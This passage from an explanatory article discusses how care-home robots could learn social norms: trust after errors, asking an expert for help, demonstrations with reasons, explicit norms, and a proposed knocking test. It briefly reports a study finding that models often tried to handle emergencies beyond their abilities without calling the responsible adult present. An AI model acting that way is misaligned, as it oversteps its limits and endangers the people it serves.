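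Drexel University quotes one of the researchers as saying that mistakes do more harm to a charming robot. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that mistakes reduce trust. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors reduced both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive. The chain from brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust to less influence appeared only with the expressive robot, but it comes from exploratory analyses. The errors also always came last, when the men may have been tired of the robot, Pepper, and checks that balanced the order gave only small support.

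The study still gives reason to be cautious about copying an admired nurse's warmth before a robot has anything like her judgment. A care home could keep its robot's manner plain until the robot has handled difficult visits well for some time.

### Calling for help, asking for reasons and stating norms

The most obvious remedy is for the robot to call a person when its confidence is low. But a robot that relies on tissues has high confidence in every room, so it would not call when it should. De Haan's team partly solved this problem by training one network to act as many policies, each using a different selection of the inputs, and asking an expert about the situations where those policies disagreed most. At the care home, a policy that used tissues and one that used tears would disagree at nearly every door in winter, and a few answers from the operator would show which to keep.

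On two simple simulated control tasks, the method worked better than DAgger while asking the expert far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to match it on one task and tens of thousands on the other. In Atari games, however, asking the expert did not help. The method also can't detect a problem if all the policies make the same mistake.

Calls also take up people's time. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 visits need a person, and the robot calls on 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It will make 40 necessary calls and 95 unnecessary ones, so about 70% of its calls will be unnecessary, and it will still miss ten visits that needed someone. Even strong models may not call when they should. Kim and colleagues found that the most common safety failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities even though a responsible adult was at home.

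There is better evidence that asking demonstrators for their reasons helps robots avoid misleading cues. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) had teachers put markers on the objects that mattered and say aloud what they were doing. The software blacked out everything else in the training pictures and trained a policy on what was left. It then trained another network to get the same information from ordinary pictures, so that the robot would not need markers later.

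In one simulated task, the robot practised picking up a red block from the left and right of a table, and then had to pick it up from the middle. After 120 demonstrations it almost always succeeded there, while robots trained by five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Dai and colleagues also planted false cues in the training of a real robot arm. For example, a can of tomatoes always stood nearby when the pan held vegetables to stir. When the can no longer went with the vegetables, their robot did better than the two alternatives. In a separate study, users needed less time in total to teach it.

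None of these tasks was social. A marker could direct the robot to the resident's face instead of the tissues, but the robot could learn that her sister had died only from a note by the operator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where demonstrators were looking to reduce causal confusion, which can help with things they notice but can't explain.

Explicit norms are the easiest to change, as the reversed New Year customs showed. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify its action, even when the norms conflict. An agent that has learned only which action to choose can't represent the conflict. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a method that treats each norm as a separate objective for a learning agent.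 An earlier version punished violations with penalties that had to be tuned by trial and error, and it needed retraining whenever a norm changed.

If engineers strictly ranked the tea robot's norms, with safety above privacy and privacy above punctuality, the slightest risk of a fall would justify walking in on anybody at any time. Having a model reason before it acts might help, though the benefit so far is small. When Li and colleagues required models to set out facts, reasons and actions in a fixed structure, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.364 to 0.385, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.336 to 0.321.

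For the tea round, it seems best to start with stated norms, because staff can correct them with a single sentence. Demonstrations accompanied by reasons would then teach the robot how to apply those norms. The robot would still need an operator for situations like the thud behind the door, at least until someone had shown that it could act on the purpose of the norms.

### Testing whether a robot grasps the point

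Researchers could show this by giving robots the same demonstrations but different reasons for the behaviour. Suppose a care home films its staff at the closed door of a quiet room. Each time, the carer knocks, hears "come in" and enters. Engineers train identical robots on these films, using a model that also accepts instructions in words. They tell half the robots that staff knock so that the people inside can refuse a visitor, and the other half that staff knock because the door opens inwards and might hit someone.

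The robots then face scenes that the films did not include:

| New scene | If knocking lets people refuse | If knocking prevents collisions |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open and two people are talking inside | Knock on the frame and wait | Go in |
| The door is closed and nobody answers | Stay out | Open the door slowly |
| A glass panel shows that the room is empty | Go in without knocking | Go in without knocking |

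A robot that grasped the purpose it was given would knock at the open door in one group and enter without knocking in the other, while one that only mimicked the films would behave the same way in both. With 100 open-door scenes for each group, a difference in knocking rates of more than about 14 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. Testing newly hired carers with the same two explanations and scenes would provide the human score that many existing tests lack.

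The researchers should again score only the robots' actions, not their explanations. They should also include some invented norms with unusual purposes, because a language model's training data already contains a great deal about familiar norms such as knocking on doors.

A harder version would leave the purpose unstated. After the robot had walked in through the open door, a carer would correct it once by knocking on the frame and waiting. The researchers would then see what the robot did at the closed door when nobody answered. If it stayed out without having been corrected there, it would have inferred from the one correction that people in the room may refuse a visitor.
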